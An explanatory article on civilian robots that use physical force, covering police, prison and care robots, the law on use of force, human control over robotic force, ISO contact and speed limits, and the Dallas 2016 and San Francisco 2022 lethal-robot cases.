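# Civilian robots that use physical force: legitimate uses, limits on harm and human control

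## Kinds of civilian force and the rules that govern it

Robots outside the military work in hospitals, warehouses, offices, prisons and police departments, and a few of them can push, hold, stun or kill a person. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, defines a robot broadly as a mechanical object that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the world. This definition includes both piloted drones and machines that navigate on their own. Use of force here means physical action on a person against that person's will, from holding to killing. People disagree about which uses of force are legitimate, and about how far engineers can build into machines limits on injury and a requirement for a human decision.

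### Four kinds of force and the jobs they go with

Most security robots use no force; they watch and call someone. *Robots are your new office security guard* (Kingson, 2023) describes office models that stand five feet tall, move at three miles an hour and look for anything from a broken fire alarm to a suspicious visitor. The news outlet Proof News counted at least 21 security robot systems in the United States over the past decade, according to NPR's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026). Russia's prison service told Lenta.ru that penal colonies in the Samara region are testing two patrol robots (*В российских колониях начали работать роботы-патрульные*, 2026). The US immigration agency ICE has a contract for Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, to search hazardous places such as border tunnels, according to *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged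 robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026). Police in Chula Vista, California, send drones ahead of patrol cars to emergency calls. By the department's own figures, a drone reaches a life-threatening call in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 for a ground unit.

Contact during help or work is the mildest of the four kinds of force, and often it does not count as force. A care robot may press hard on a patient's body to lift them out of bed with their agreement, but the same lift becomes a use of force once the patient refuses it. This category also includes accidents in which a machine hurts someone nobody meant it to touch. Isaacs and colleagues cite civilian drones that fell on people's heads, hit cyclists and sliced off the tips of noses.

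Restraint stops a person from leaving or from moving freely. The best-known candidate is the RT-G, a spherical police robot made by the Chinese company Logon Technology. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) gives its weight as 275 pounds and its top speed as 22 miles an hour. It has assisted police patrols in the commercial districts of Wenzhou, and its tools include a net shooter for catching a suspect at close range, according to Fox News' *China rolls out its crime-fighting ball to chase down criminals*. Accounts differ on what it does without an officer. Communications of the ACM's *Police in China Take Rolling Robot on Patrol* says it tracks and identifies targets, while heise's *Fighting crime* says it either alerts officers or arrests and incapacitates wanted people with its own weapons. The claim that it makes arrests deserves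 caution until someone documents one. A collision with the robot could also injure someone badly, because at full speed it carries roughly 5,900 joules, more than twice the energy of an 80-kilogram person sprinting at 8 metres a second.

The third kind of force is less-lethal weapons, which are meant to incapacitate with a low risk of death. The clearest current example is PROTECT, a robot built by the Singapore Prison Service (2026) that patrols set routes on its own and carries pepper spray, a long-range acoustic device and a light meant to distract people. It weighs 510 kilograms, and its spray reaches five metres (Mujibah, 2026, *Robots to be deployed to stop fights in Singapore prisons*). At the press demonstration, two officers acted out a fight, and the robot, under remote control, drove through a plastic chair, stopped and sprayed them with water. Three prisons were to receive one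 robot each from October 2026. The service has reason to want help, since assaults rose from 54.4 per 10,000 inmates in 2024 to 76.7 in 2025.

More than a decade earlier, South Korea tried a prison robot that was not designed to use force. The four-wheeled machine, also five feet tall, was to patrol a jail in Pohang at night and look for injured or hostile inmates. "The robots are not terminators," a professor on the project told the Los Angeles Times in *South Korean robot prison guards* (2011). When testing began, the robot's task was to alert human guards if it found trouble (Yirka, 2012, *Robot guards being tested in South Korea*). It had no feature for physical interaction with prisoners, a choice that Digital Trends' *Meet South Korea's new robotic prison guards* connects with inmates' worry about rough handling. Singapore and South Korea gave similar machines similar rounds but made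 different choices about force, so the job of prison guard does not by itself determine how much force a robot needs.

Lethal force has so far come from machines built for other purposes. Bomb-disposal robots let a technician inspect or destroy a device from a distance, but police have also used them for other tasks. In 2016, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded suspect, and police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. Both departments used ordinary hardware but changed its load and purpose. This is one reason a rule that covers only purpose-built weapons would miss many cases.

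### The law of force in peacetime

The law of war permits killing that would be a crime in peacetime. The main international text on police force in peacetime is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms*, which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana in 1990. It is not a treaty, but many of its key norms are widely recognized as binding international law, according to Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*.

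Principle 4 sets out the requirement of necessity. Officials must try non-violent means as far as possible and may use force only as a last resort, when other means fail or hold no promise of success. Principle 5 requires force to be in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and to the lawful aim. It also requires officials to keep injury to a minimum and get medical aid to anyone hurt. A robot that uses pepper spray cannot at present wash out anyone's eyes, so the duty of aid still requires people close by.

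The rules for firearms are stricter. Principle 9 allows officers to use them in self-defence or in defence of others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and in a few related cases, such as arresting a person who presents that danger and resists. In all these cases, officers may use firearms only when gentler means are insufficient, and may intentionally kill only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Principle 10 also requires officers to give a clear warning, with enough time for the person to heed it, unless the delay would unduly endanger the officers or other people, or a warning would be pointless.

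An officer who steers a robot from another building is in no danger from the suspect, so he can rarely plead self-defence or skip the warning for his own safety, though he can still plead defence of others. On this reading, the 1990 text restricts a remote operator more than an officer at the scene, although its drafters had only the officer at the scene in mind.

Principle 2 encourages governments to develop less-lethal weapons to reduce death and injury, while principle 3 calls for careful evaluation and control of them because of the risk to bystanders. In prisons, principle 15 permits force only when strictly necessary for security and order or when someone's safety is under threat. Singapore's stated trigger is an inmate's failure to comply with a lawful instruction, "where necessary". Principle 15 would not permit force for disobedience alone, but it plainly would permit force against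 an inmate who keeps beating another after a warning.

The United States uses a looser national standard. Under the Fourth Amendment, force by police during a stop or arrest must be "objectively reasonable" from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene. *Part II*, a page from FLETC, the federal training centres for police, lists the usual factors: the severity of the crime, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he resisted or fled. Courts weigh these together with everything else the officer knew. The UN text makes last resort a separate requirement, but US courts treat the availability of gentler means as one circumstance among many. Asaro (2016), in *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, argues that federal, state and local rules in the United States all fall short of the international standard.

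In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court clarified how much context the American test requires. An officer had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls, jumped onto the doorsill as the car began to move, and fired two seconds later. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and found the shooting lawful. The justices unanimously rejected that method, holding that a court must consider the whole encounter, including the reason for the stop, and that there is no "on/off switch" for reasonableness. A robot applying the American test would repeat the lower courts' mistake if its program scored only the threat in the current camera frame.

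FindLaw, a legal information site, points out that the constitutional test is the same for a gun, a fist or a robot. But Isaacs and colleagues note that police policies and training assume an officer who is present and may fear for his life. That fear is much of what makes quick force reasonable. When an officer operates a robot remotely, courts will have to decide what a reasonable person would do from behind a screen, with more time and less personal danger.

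### Who may use force

The UN principles apply to "law enforcement officials", meaning officers with police powers, especially powers of arrest and detention. The term includes soldiers and state security forces when they exercise those powers. Additional rules apply to prison officers.

Private guards generally have much less authority than police. Details vary by country, but a guard without police powers mostly relies on the rights that any person has. He may defend himself or someone else against an imminent attack, with no more force than the attack requires, and in many places he may make a limited citizen's arrest or remove a trespasser. Robots are sometimes marketed for uses beyond these rights. Asaro notes that a South African company, Desert Wolf, marketed a drone with tear-gas pellet guns to mining companies for use against striking workers. Dispersing a strike does not count as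 defending someone from attack just because the weapon is less lethal.

A robot has none of these rights itself. It is property, so a person who smashes it damages property, and it has no life to protect by force. The serious argument is for robot defence of others, meaning force against an attacker to protect a third person, although some papers speak of "robot self-defence". The legal authority for that force has to come from the people who deploy the robot, so a mining company cannot give a drone a power that its own guards lack.

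### Degrees of human control

Suppose an armed man has entered an office building at night. Two cleaners have locked themselves in a room on the third floor, and a patrol robot with a pepper-spray nozzle is one floor below. The human role in the robot's response can take four forms.

- Remote control: a guard at a desk drives the robot upstairs by video, aims the nozzle and triggers each burst.
- Human authorisation: the robot finds the man, follows him and keeps the nozzle on him, but the valve stays shut until the guard approves.
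- Human supervision with a veto: the robot selects the man and begins a countdown of, say, ten seconds. The guard can cancel it. If the guard does nothing, the robot sprays.
- Autonomous use of force: the robot selects the man and sprays him, with no human decision on that act.

The difference between authorisation and veto matters when the guard is slow, distracted or cut off by a lost signal. A robot that needs approval will then do nothing, which may leave the cleaners unprotected, while one that acts unless vetoed will go ahead, even if it has mistaken someone else for the intruder. Such mistakes are plausible. In Chula Vista, a caller reported a man waving a gun, but the drone operator saw that it was a lighter. Even a correct identification may not justify force. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the idea that an unarmed person who breaks into a home at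 night is automatically dangerous. The robot in the example would have to tell a burglar from a gunman, and a gunman from a plain-clothes officer.

The main argument against making a robot wait for a guard's approval before using force is speed. A gunman can fire several times while the guard studies a video feed, and the delay becomes harder to defend as the threat becomes more certain. This argument is strongest when an attack is already under way and weak for almost everything else that guards deal with.

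Bomb-disposal robots are largely remote-controlled, while some patrol robots run their rounds with nobody watching. A single robot can also fall at several points on this scale. PROTECT navigates by itself, but an officer in the control centre has to activate the spray. At present its built-in AI model only recognises humans, an engineer told Lianhe Zaobao in *三台监狱巡逻监管机器人下月起试用 可远程喷刺激性喷雾应对冲突*. A product described as "autonomous" may move by itself but need a person to operate its weapon. Mujibah reports that PROTECT is still in development and "for now" cannot detect a situation and act on it alone, though a later version might be able to.

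### Two meanings of avoiding harm

Makers and critics both want robots that avoid harm, but they can mean different things by it. They may mean that a robot must not exceed a stated level of injury or risk in any single use, or that it must cause less harm overall than would have occurred without it.

Suppose intruders like the one above would injure an average of one person per incident without a robot present. With the spray robot, injuries to bystanders fall to 0.4 per incident, and the robot itself injures 0.1 people, usually the intruder. The total falls from 1 to 0.5, so the robot meets a standard that compares injuries with and without it, but not one that allows zero injuries.

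A rule that a robot must never injure a person or risk doing so rules out any use of force. Pepper spray works because it hurts, and a net that stops a running man may also make him fall. Less powerful tools reduce the risk without removing it, and a tool too weak to ever injure anyone is probably too weak to stop a determined attacker. Looser limits are workable, such as banning firearms, banning spray at the face from very close range, and capping speed near people. Their main advantage is that engineers can test them before anyone is in danger. But they apply only to the robot's actions and don't account for what the intruder does to the cleaners.

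The comparison also has weaknesses, starting with the baseline. McClurg compared virtual victims with a robot present against a control group without one, which is hard to reproduce in a city. Asaro objects that if the baseline is current police practice, the bar is frighteningly low. It is also unclear whether distance reduces or increases harm. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that an operator who doesn't fear for his own life could hold fire, wait for a negotiator, or bring a Taser close enough to use instead of a gun. But they also note that a suspect on a screen may seem less of a person, and that responsibility becomes diffuse when several people share the decision. They call for more study. Harm also has to be counted across all encounters, because a robot that halves the injuries per encounter but leads a department to have three times as many encounters increases total injuries by half.

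Peacetime law uses both meanings. The necessity test compares the force used with gentler means that might have worked. Proportionality sets a ceiling on harm that rises and falls with the threat. This ceiling protects the attacker as well as the victims, so a robot could not lawfully blind a shoplifter even if doing so reduced the total harm.

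## Robots that touch, lift and hold people in care and at work

Factories already run robots under measurable limits on harm. Collaborative robots, or cobots, are mechanical arms that work beside people without a cage. Their makers give them light parts, rounded edges and sensors because they expect an arm to bump into someone now and then. Employers want them for speed. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) cites studies in which people and robots working together cut cycle times by up to half compared with people alone. The factory rules set a numerical limit for each part of the body and are the most developed limits on harm that exist for robots, although they cover bumps rather than the use of force.

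### Pain limits for each part of the body

In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits on the force and pressure a robot may apply to a person, in a technical specification called ISO/TS 15066. The specification describes four ways for a person and a robot to share a space. The robot can stop when someone comes in, a worker can guide the robot by hand, or the robot can slow down and stop as a person gets closer. In the fourth mode, power and force limiting, the robot keeps moving and may touch people, but only below the force and pressure limits.

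In February 2025, ISO issued a third edition of ISO 10218-1, its safety standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025), and it revised part 2, on installing them, the same year. According to Zanella and colleagues, part 2 now contains the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066, unchanged, as Annex M. The revision also stops treating robots themselves as collaborative and applies the term only to applications, meaning a particular robot doing a particular job with a particular tool. The tool matters because an arm holding a knife poses a different hazard from the same arm holding a sponge.

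The limits mark the onset of pain, not injury. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find how much pressure causes pain, and ISO combined their results with older German recommendations on workplace safety. The limit on sustained force to the chest is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object. ISO doubles the limit for contacts shorter than half a second, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. According to *Safe physical HRI* (2019), the specification does not allow a moving robot to hit the head at all.

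Researchers dispute how reliable these numbers are. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, says they came from a literature survey and were never verified on human subjects, which is hard to reconcile with the Mainz measurements. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues call most of them preliminary in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. On either account, the doubled limits look less well supported, because the Mainz team pressed slowly and did not test impacts. Fraunhofer IFF has since struck and pinched more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressure gauge, and it proposes the resulting limits as replacements for ISO's.

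A pain limit leaves a healthy worker some margin before injury, but that margin may be much thinner for a nursing-home resident with fragile skin and brittle bones. The Mainz sample included no such people.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot cannot measure the force of a collision before it happens, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. They model the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k.

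When they collide, the spring compresses until the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed. At that instant the compression, and so the force, is at its greatest. Momentum does not change in the collision, which gives the shared speed v*:

m_R v = (m_R + m_H) v*

The kinetic energy was ½ m_R v² before contact and is ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² at the peak. The difference has gone into the spring. Substituting for v* gives

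energy in the spring = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is the reduced mass of the pair, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring under a force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the highest speed at which the peak force stays within F:

v = F / √(μk)

ISO derives the same formula by assuming that the collision dissipates all the lost energy. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any rebound and what happens afterwards cannot change that peak.

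A robot arm with 40 kilograms of moving parts and an empty gripper has an effective mass of 20 kilograms under ISO's rule of thumb, which adds half the mass of the moving parts to the load. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces ISO's figures for the chest, which are a sustained limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The reduced mass of the arm and chest together is then 13.3 kilograms, and the limit for a brief contact is 280 newtons.

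v = 280 / √(13.3 × 25,000) ≈ 0.49 metres per second

The energy transferred to the chest is 280² / (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules. *Safe physical HRI* gives a similar speed, 0.50 metres per second, for a real arm with 23.9 kilograms of moving parts, using a limit on pressure over one square centimetre. Both speeds are about a third of walking pace.

By the same calculation, the spherical police robot from Logon Technology would transfer nearly 1,500 joules to a person's chest at its top speed, more than 900 times the limit. The model is surely wrong that far outside its range, but the gap gives an idea of how much policing machines and factory machines differ. A drone used to ram an attacker would be meant to exceed the limits.

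The table applies the formula to other parts of the body, using the figures that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce and the same 20-kilogram robot. The last column is for a person who cannot move away, for example with a hand caught between the robot and a tabletop. It uses the sustained limit and treats the body part as immovable, so μ equals the robot's whole effective mass.

| Body region | Sustained limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed limit, free to move (m/s) | Speed limit, pinned (m/s) |
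|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 30 | 3 | 1.07 | 0.19 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.34 | 0.11 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 50 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

A free hand can withstand a fast impact because it is light and recoils. If the hand is pinned, the robot's permitted speed falls by a factor of twelve. Zanella and colleagues object that ISO accounts for pinning only by changing the force limit, without changing the masses in its formula. They recommend using the version of the formula that treats the body as immovable wherever a person might be trapped. The 75 kilograms assigned to the thigh is the mass of a whole person, on the assumption that a standing worker's leg has no room to recoil.

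A narrow gripper concentrates force on a smaller area than a rounded robot forearm does, so it can exceed the pressure limit even when the total force is acceptable.

### How a controller enforces the limit

Force sensors can stop a robot's arm when they detect contact, and laser scanners or cameras can slow it when they detect a person nearby. But in the chest example, the force peaks about 36 milliseconds after the first touch, so the sensor, computer and brakes would have to stop the arm in less time than that. The arm therefore has to be moving slowly before contact. The controller in *Safe physical HRI* begins to slow the arm when a person is about 0.73 metres away, so that any collision happens at a speed within the limit.

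Other designs change other terms of the formula. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi built a controller that makes an arm yield as if it were lighter, so it can move faster for the same peak force. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) restates the limit as a maximum energy transfer and presents a controller that keeps the robot within it.

A control barrier function is a more general tool. The engineer writes a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a speed limit, h can simply be the permitted speed minus the actual speed. The controller then accepts only commands that satisfy

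dh/dt ≥ −α h

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. Far from the limit, h is large and the condition hardly restricts anything. As h shrinks, so does the rate at which it may go on shrinking, and at the limit it may not shrink at all. When the planning software asks for a movement that would break the condition, the controller replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

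With the chest limit of 0.49 metres per second and α set to 5 per second, an arm moving at 0.40 metres per second may accelerate by no more than 5 × 0.09, or 0.45 metres per second squared. If the planner's command is 2, the controller reduces it to 0.45. At 0.49 metres per second, the controller allows no acceleration. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe earlier work that used control barrier functions to enforce ISO's speeds, including speeds low enough for the robot to stop before it reaches the person.

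The condition mathematically guarantees that a robot that starts within the limit stays within it, but only for the robot as modelled in the equations. If the arm is holding a 10-kilogram part that the software does not know about, its effective mass rises to 30 kilograms. A collision at exactly 0.49 metres per second then produces a force of nearly 320 newtons, which is above the limit even though the controller has worked correctly. ISO's rule of thumb for effective mass can be wrong even without an unknown load. Zanella and colleagues report that it is often too cautious, but that in some arm positions the real effective mass is higher than the rule gives. If a camera misses a worker behind a pallet, the controller does not slow the robot in response, and if someone steps out suddenly, the permitted speed may drop faster than the robot can brake.

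For a known arm bolted to a known floor, engineers can keep these errors small by testing.

### Humanoids and the missing standard

Braking is usually the safe response for a fixed arm. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting its power to protect someone may make it fall on them. A 60-kilogram machine whose centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres releases about 470 joules. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but the chest limit in the example was 1.6 joules.

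Existing standards do not deal with this. In a report on humanoids, the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable when it stands still. According to the proposal for a new standard sent to ISO's members, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal-care robots, does not cover industrial sites.

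The new standard is ISO 25785-1. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, dates the start of drafting to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around the middle of 2028. In June 2026 ISO listed the text as a committee draft. It covers legged and self-balancing wheeled robots in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It excludes robots in homes and hospitals, and any robot whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. It would therefore not cover a humanoid that helps in a nursing home or one that a guard steers by remote control.

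There is little public evidence on how badly a humanoid robot can hurt someone, and the most specific figures come from a lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, sued it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports that the complaint describes impact tests in which a robot produced twenty times the force at which people feel pain, and more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. Gruendel also claims that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door. According to the law firm DDG's summary of the complaint, the blow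 allegedly just missed an employee, and the company had no formal system for reporting incidents.

Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure AI replied that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court.

The test figures are one side's claims in a dispute over a dismissal. Even if accurate, they show the worst the machine can do, not how often it would hit anyone. Like a forklift, a robot strong enough to carry boxes can injure a person. The allegation about incident reporting may matter more than the one about skull injuries, because a company that does not record near misses cannot estimate the risk of a serious accident. Figure AI has forecast that more than 200,000 of its robots will be in factories and homes by 2029, but the draft standard does not cover homes.

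### Care robots and the principle of "do no harm"

ISO 13482 is the main standard for personal-care robots. Its 2014 edition covers mobile servants, devices that help a person to move, and machines that carry a person. It requires makers to remove hazards by design where they can, add protection against those that remain, and warn users about the rest. It does not apply to robots for military or public force, such as police robots, or to medical devices, so a hospital's lifting robot may come under medical-device rules instead.

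ISO 13482 differs from the factory rules mainly in that it covers robots that may have to touch people to do their job, whereas contact in a factory is usually an accident. The factory force limits do not transfer well to care work. A 70-kilogram patient weighs about 690 newtons, more than three times the factory limit for sustained force on the back, so a lifting robot has to spread the load over wide supports and several parts of the body. The robot also needs a purpose for the contact, which a pain limit does not provide.

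Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, propose starting from medicine's principle of nonmaleficence, or "do no harm". As they define it, the principle gives priority to not causing harm directly and treats causing harm as worse than allowing it. It would forbid killing one person to save five. A robot under this principle would not be allowed to injure one patient to protect two others, even if this meant fewer injuries overall.

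Hutler and colleagues bind the robot, and not just its owner, because of what they call the Partnership Principle. Under this principle, a person may not hand a task to an autonomous robot unless they reasonably believe that it will not violate the person's own moral and legal duties. For example, a nurse who may not force a patient to take a bath may not send a robot to do it. Hutler and colleagues do not treat the principle as an axiom, and it has exceptions. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps someone's toe does too little damage to put its owner in breach of a duty.

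Most of their paper is about how much "do no harm" leaves open. One problem is deciding which effects count as harm. A surgeon's incision damages the body but is acceptable, while a nicked artery in the same operation is not, so a surgical robot needs to distinguish cuts by their role in the task. Harm can also be emotional, financial or a loss of dignity. One of them is developing a map of possible harms that links features of objects to the vulnerabilities of particular people. Under this approach, a rug is dangerous to someone who walks with a frame, but not in itself.

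Another question is how far the robot's responsibility extends. An eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing a fall on the floor above, but it might be responsible for calling an ambulance if it hears someone fall there. Responsibility can also grow during a task. If a surgical robot leaves a sponge inside a patient, it has caused the infection that follows, even though it only failed to act. Hutler and colleagues think some of these boundaries are political choices that a society should make through its democratic institutions rather than leave to a design team.

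### Patients who resist or walk into danger

Suppose an 84-year-old woman has agreed to let a robot move her from her bed to a chair. Halfway there, she pushes against the machine and tells it to stop. Padded grips hold her upper arms with 100 newtons each, and a sling takes the rest of her weight. She has withdrawn her consent, so if the robot continues, it is moving her by force, even though each grip is within the 150-newton factory limit for sustained contact with the upper arm.

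A rule to stop immediately does not work either, because it would leave her hanging in the air. As in the sponge example, the robot has begun the lift and is responsible for ending it safely. A better rule is to lower her onto the nearest support, let go and call a nurse. The robot can follow this rule without working out whether she is confused, which is an advantage because Hutler and colleagues doubt that robots should judge a patient's autonomy, let alone challenge it.

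Some patients push by reflex, or because they don't understand what is happening, and a good nurse might calm them and finish the job. A robot that follows the rule and treats every push as a refusal will leave some of them lying in a wet bed. On a well-staffed ward they would wait a few minutes, but in a home that bought the robot because it could not find staff, they could wait half the night. That long wait is the best argument for letting the robot continue, but in such a home nobody would notice if it continued wrongly. The rule should therefore probably stay, and the home should have to keep someone within call.

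The second case is harder. A man with dementia walks at night towards a door that opens onto a busy road, and only a robot is there. Hutler and colleagues think a robot may have to intervene when a young child is about to swallow a small object, but may not be responsible when a competent adult does something risky. Which example fits the man depends on his mental capacity, which they would rather not have a robot assess.

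In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows a carer to restrain someone who lacks capacity only if the carer reasonably believes that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to that person, and only in proportion to the likelihood and seriousness of the harm. The same two tests, necessity and proportionality, govern police use of force. A robot does not hold beliefs, so a human would have to hold the reasonable belief that restraint is necessary, either at the time or in advance.

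The Act also counts restricting a person's movement as restraint, whether or not they resist. A robot that blocks the doorway is therefore restraining the man even if it never touches him, and it meets every limit in ISO's table. If it grips his arm with 200 newtons for three seconds to keep him from stepping in front of a car, it exceeds the limit for sustained contact but has very likely done the right thing. Contact limits can make a restraint gentler, but they don't establish whether it is justified. A proposed ban on restraint by robots would probably prohibit this roadside grip along with the abuses the ban is meant to prevent.

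Often the robot would not need to touch him, because it can speak to him, turn on the lights and alert the staff without using force. When that is not enough, the most defensible arrangement is for a person to authorise any force. A nurse who sees the man on a screen could approve blocking the door for the two minutes it takes her to get there. Staff could also decide beforehand, in his care plan, that the robot may block this door at night but may never hold him. A standing permission is weaker than a decision made on the spot, because capacity in dementia can change from one evening to the next, and he may be going out to meet his daughter.

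## Lethal force by remote control: Dallas in 2016 and San Francisco in 2022

A police commander can remotely authorise far greater force than the nurse in the care home, who could authorise a robot to block a door. In 2016, the Dallas police chief authorised the use of a robot to kill a suspect. In 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed its decision a week later.

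### The killing in Dallas

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire during a protest against police brutality in downtown Dallas, killing five police officers and injuring nine other people. Officers cornered him inside an El Centro College building, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper*, and negotiators tried to persuade him to come out. But Police Magazine's *San Francisco Police Can Now Use Robots for Potentially Deadly Force* (2022) places him in a parking garage and reports that he was getting ready to fight the SWAT team.

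The police then sent in a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives, and the blast killed the gunman. FOX 5 Atlanta reports that command staff agreed to the plan. KFYO's *Grand Jury Clears Dallas Police in 2016 Sniper Shooting* reports that the police chief, David Brown, said the decision was his and that he made it because negotiations had failed. He chose the robot rather than risk losing more officers in a gunfight. The New Republic reported that at a press conference the next day, he called using the robot a last resort after a long standoff had turned into a shootout.

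On 31 January 2018, prosecutors announced that a grand jury had declined to charge the officers. Every police shooting in the county has to go before a grand jury, a prosecutor explained in CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*, so the referral was no sign of suspicion. The decision not to charge isn't strong evidence that the killing was necessary, because a grand jury decides whether to bring a criminal charge, and police shootings rarely lead to one. Stanley (2022), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), notes that over 98 percent of US police shootings since 2013 have led to no criminal charges.

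Outsiders have had little evidence to check the decision against. According to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018), the authorities were still withholding the ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts when the case closed.

### San Francisco's permission and ban

San Francisco took up the question because a state law, AB 481, requires California police to get an elected body's approval for written rules on their military-style equipment, which includes remote-controlled robots. The city's police had 17 of these robots, of which 12 worked, and one was the same model that Dallas had used. A police spokesman told Mission Local (2022) that the department had never used a robot to attack anyone. The rule on robots went through five versions between May and December 2022.

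- The police department's first draft did not mention lethal force by robots at all.
- Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee reviewing the draft, added: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person."
- The police struck out his sentence. Their replacement allowed robots to use deadly force when a risk to life was imminent and would "outweigh any other force option".
- On 29 November, the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, approved a tighter text by 8 votes to 3. Officers had to face an imminent risk to life. They also had to have tried other means without success, or to have evaluated those means and concluded that they would fail. Only the police chief or one of two senior deputies could authorise the robot.
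- On 6 December, the board replaced the permission with a ban: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option."

The third version was badly written as well as permissive. It's hard to see how a risk could outweigh a "force option", and an officer couldn't tell from the sentence whether he had to try anything else first. The fourth version did deal with alternatives, but opponents objected to the word "or". In a letter quoted in 48 Hills' *Major pushback against killer police robots; will it be enough?*, 44 community and civil-liberties groups pointed out that it let police send in the robot without first trying anything gentler. That is true, but the UN principles on police force contain much the same "or", since they also allow force when other means hold no promise of success. A rule that made officers try a hopeless measure first could get a hostage killed. The greater weakness of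 the San Francisco text was that a senior police officer would always judge whether the alternatives were hopeless.

In *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the police department said it wanted the option of using a robot to deliver an explosive charge, either to break into a building that held an armed person or to incapacitate or disorient that person. It said it had no plans to put guns on robots. The chief, William Scott, called using explosives this way a last resort at a time when mass violence was becoming more common. According to The Robot Report, the mayor's office agreed that police should be able to use technology that could end an attack on innocent people.

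In its statement, the police department classed such an explosive charge as "intermediate" force, and moved it up a category only if it seriously injured or killed someone. Officers have to choose a weapon before they know the result, so the category should depend on the risk. Explosives set off near a person carry a high risk of death even when officers only mean to stun.

On 5 December, dozens of protesters gathered outside City Hall, joined by the three supervisors who had voted no. More than 50 local organisations eventually signed the letter against the policy, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Supervisor Gordon Mar, who had voted for the policy, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent it set for other cities, according to Police Magazine (2022). Accounts of the result differ because the board voted twice on 6 December. Eight of the eleven supervisors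 voted to add the ban and send the old wording back to committee, with Dorsey, Mandelman and Stefani against, according to the SF Independent Journal. The board then unanimously passed the whole equipment policy, including the ban.

Five supervisors had changed sides in a week. Some of their colleagues complained that nothing of substance had changed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco "killer police robots" plan put on hold* (2022). They had a point, since the public had become angry but no new evidence about robots had appeared. Supervisor Dean Preston replied that the public had not had enough time to speak. The San Francisco Police Commission's *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2023) reports 11 public hearings on the equipment rules, but the wording on lethal robots was added late in that process.

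The outcry over the first draft obscured the fact that, until 2022, San Francisco had neither approved nor prohibited force by robots, so its police could have improvised as the Dallas police did. A policy that did not mention lethal robots would have left them free to do so without special conditions, and would probably have drawn no protest. Jennifer Tu of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that tracked these policies across California, told Mission Local that most departments had not mentioned robots. However, Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher interviewed in Marketplace's *Real-world RoboCop* (2022), found the improvisation in Dallas much less concerning than a standing policy, because a policy permits regular use. Both views can be right, since written permission may make a rare act routine, but without a rule the decision is left to whoever is in command at the time.

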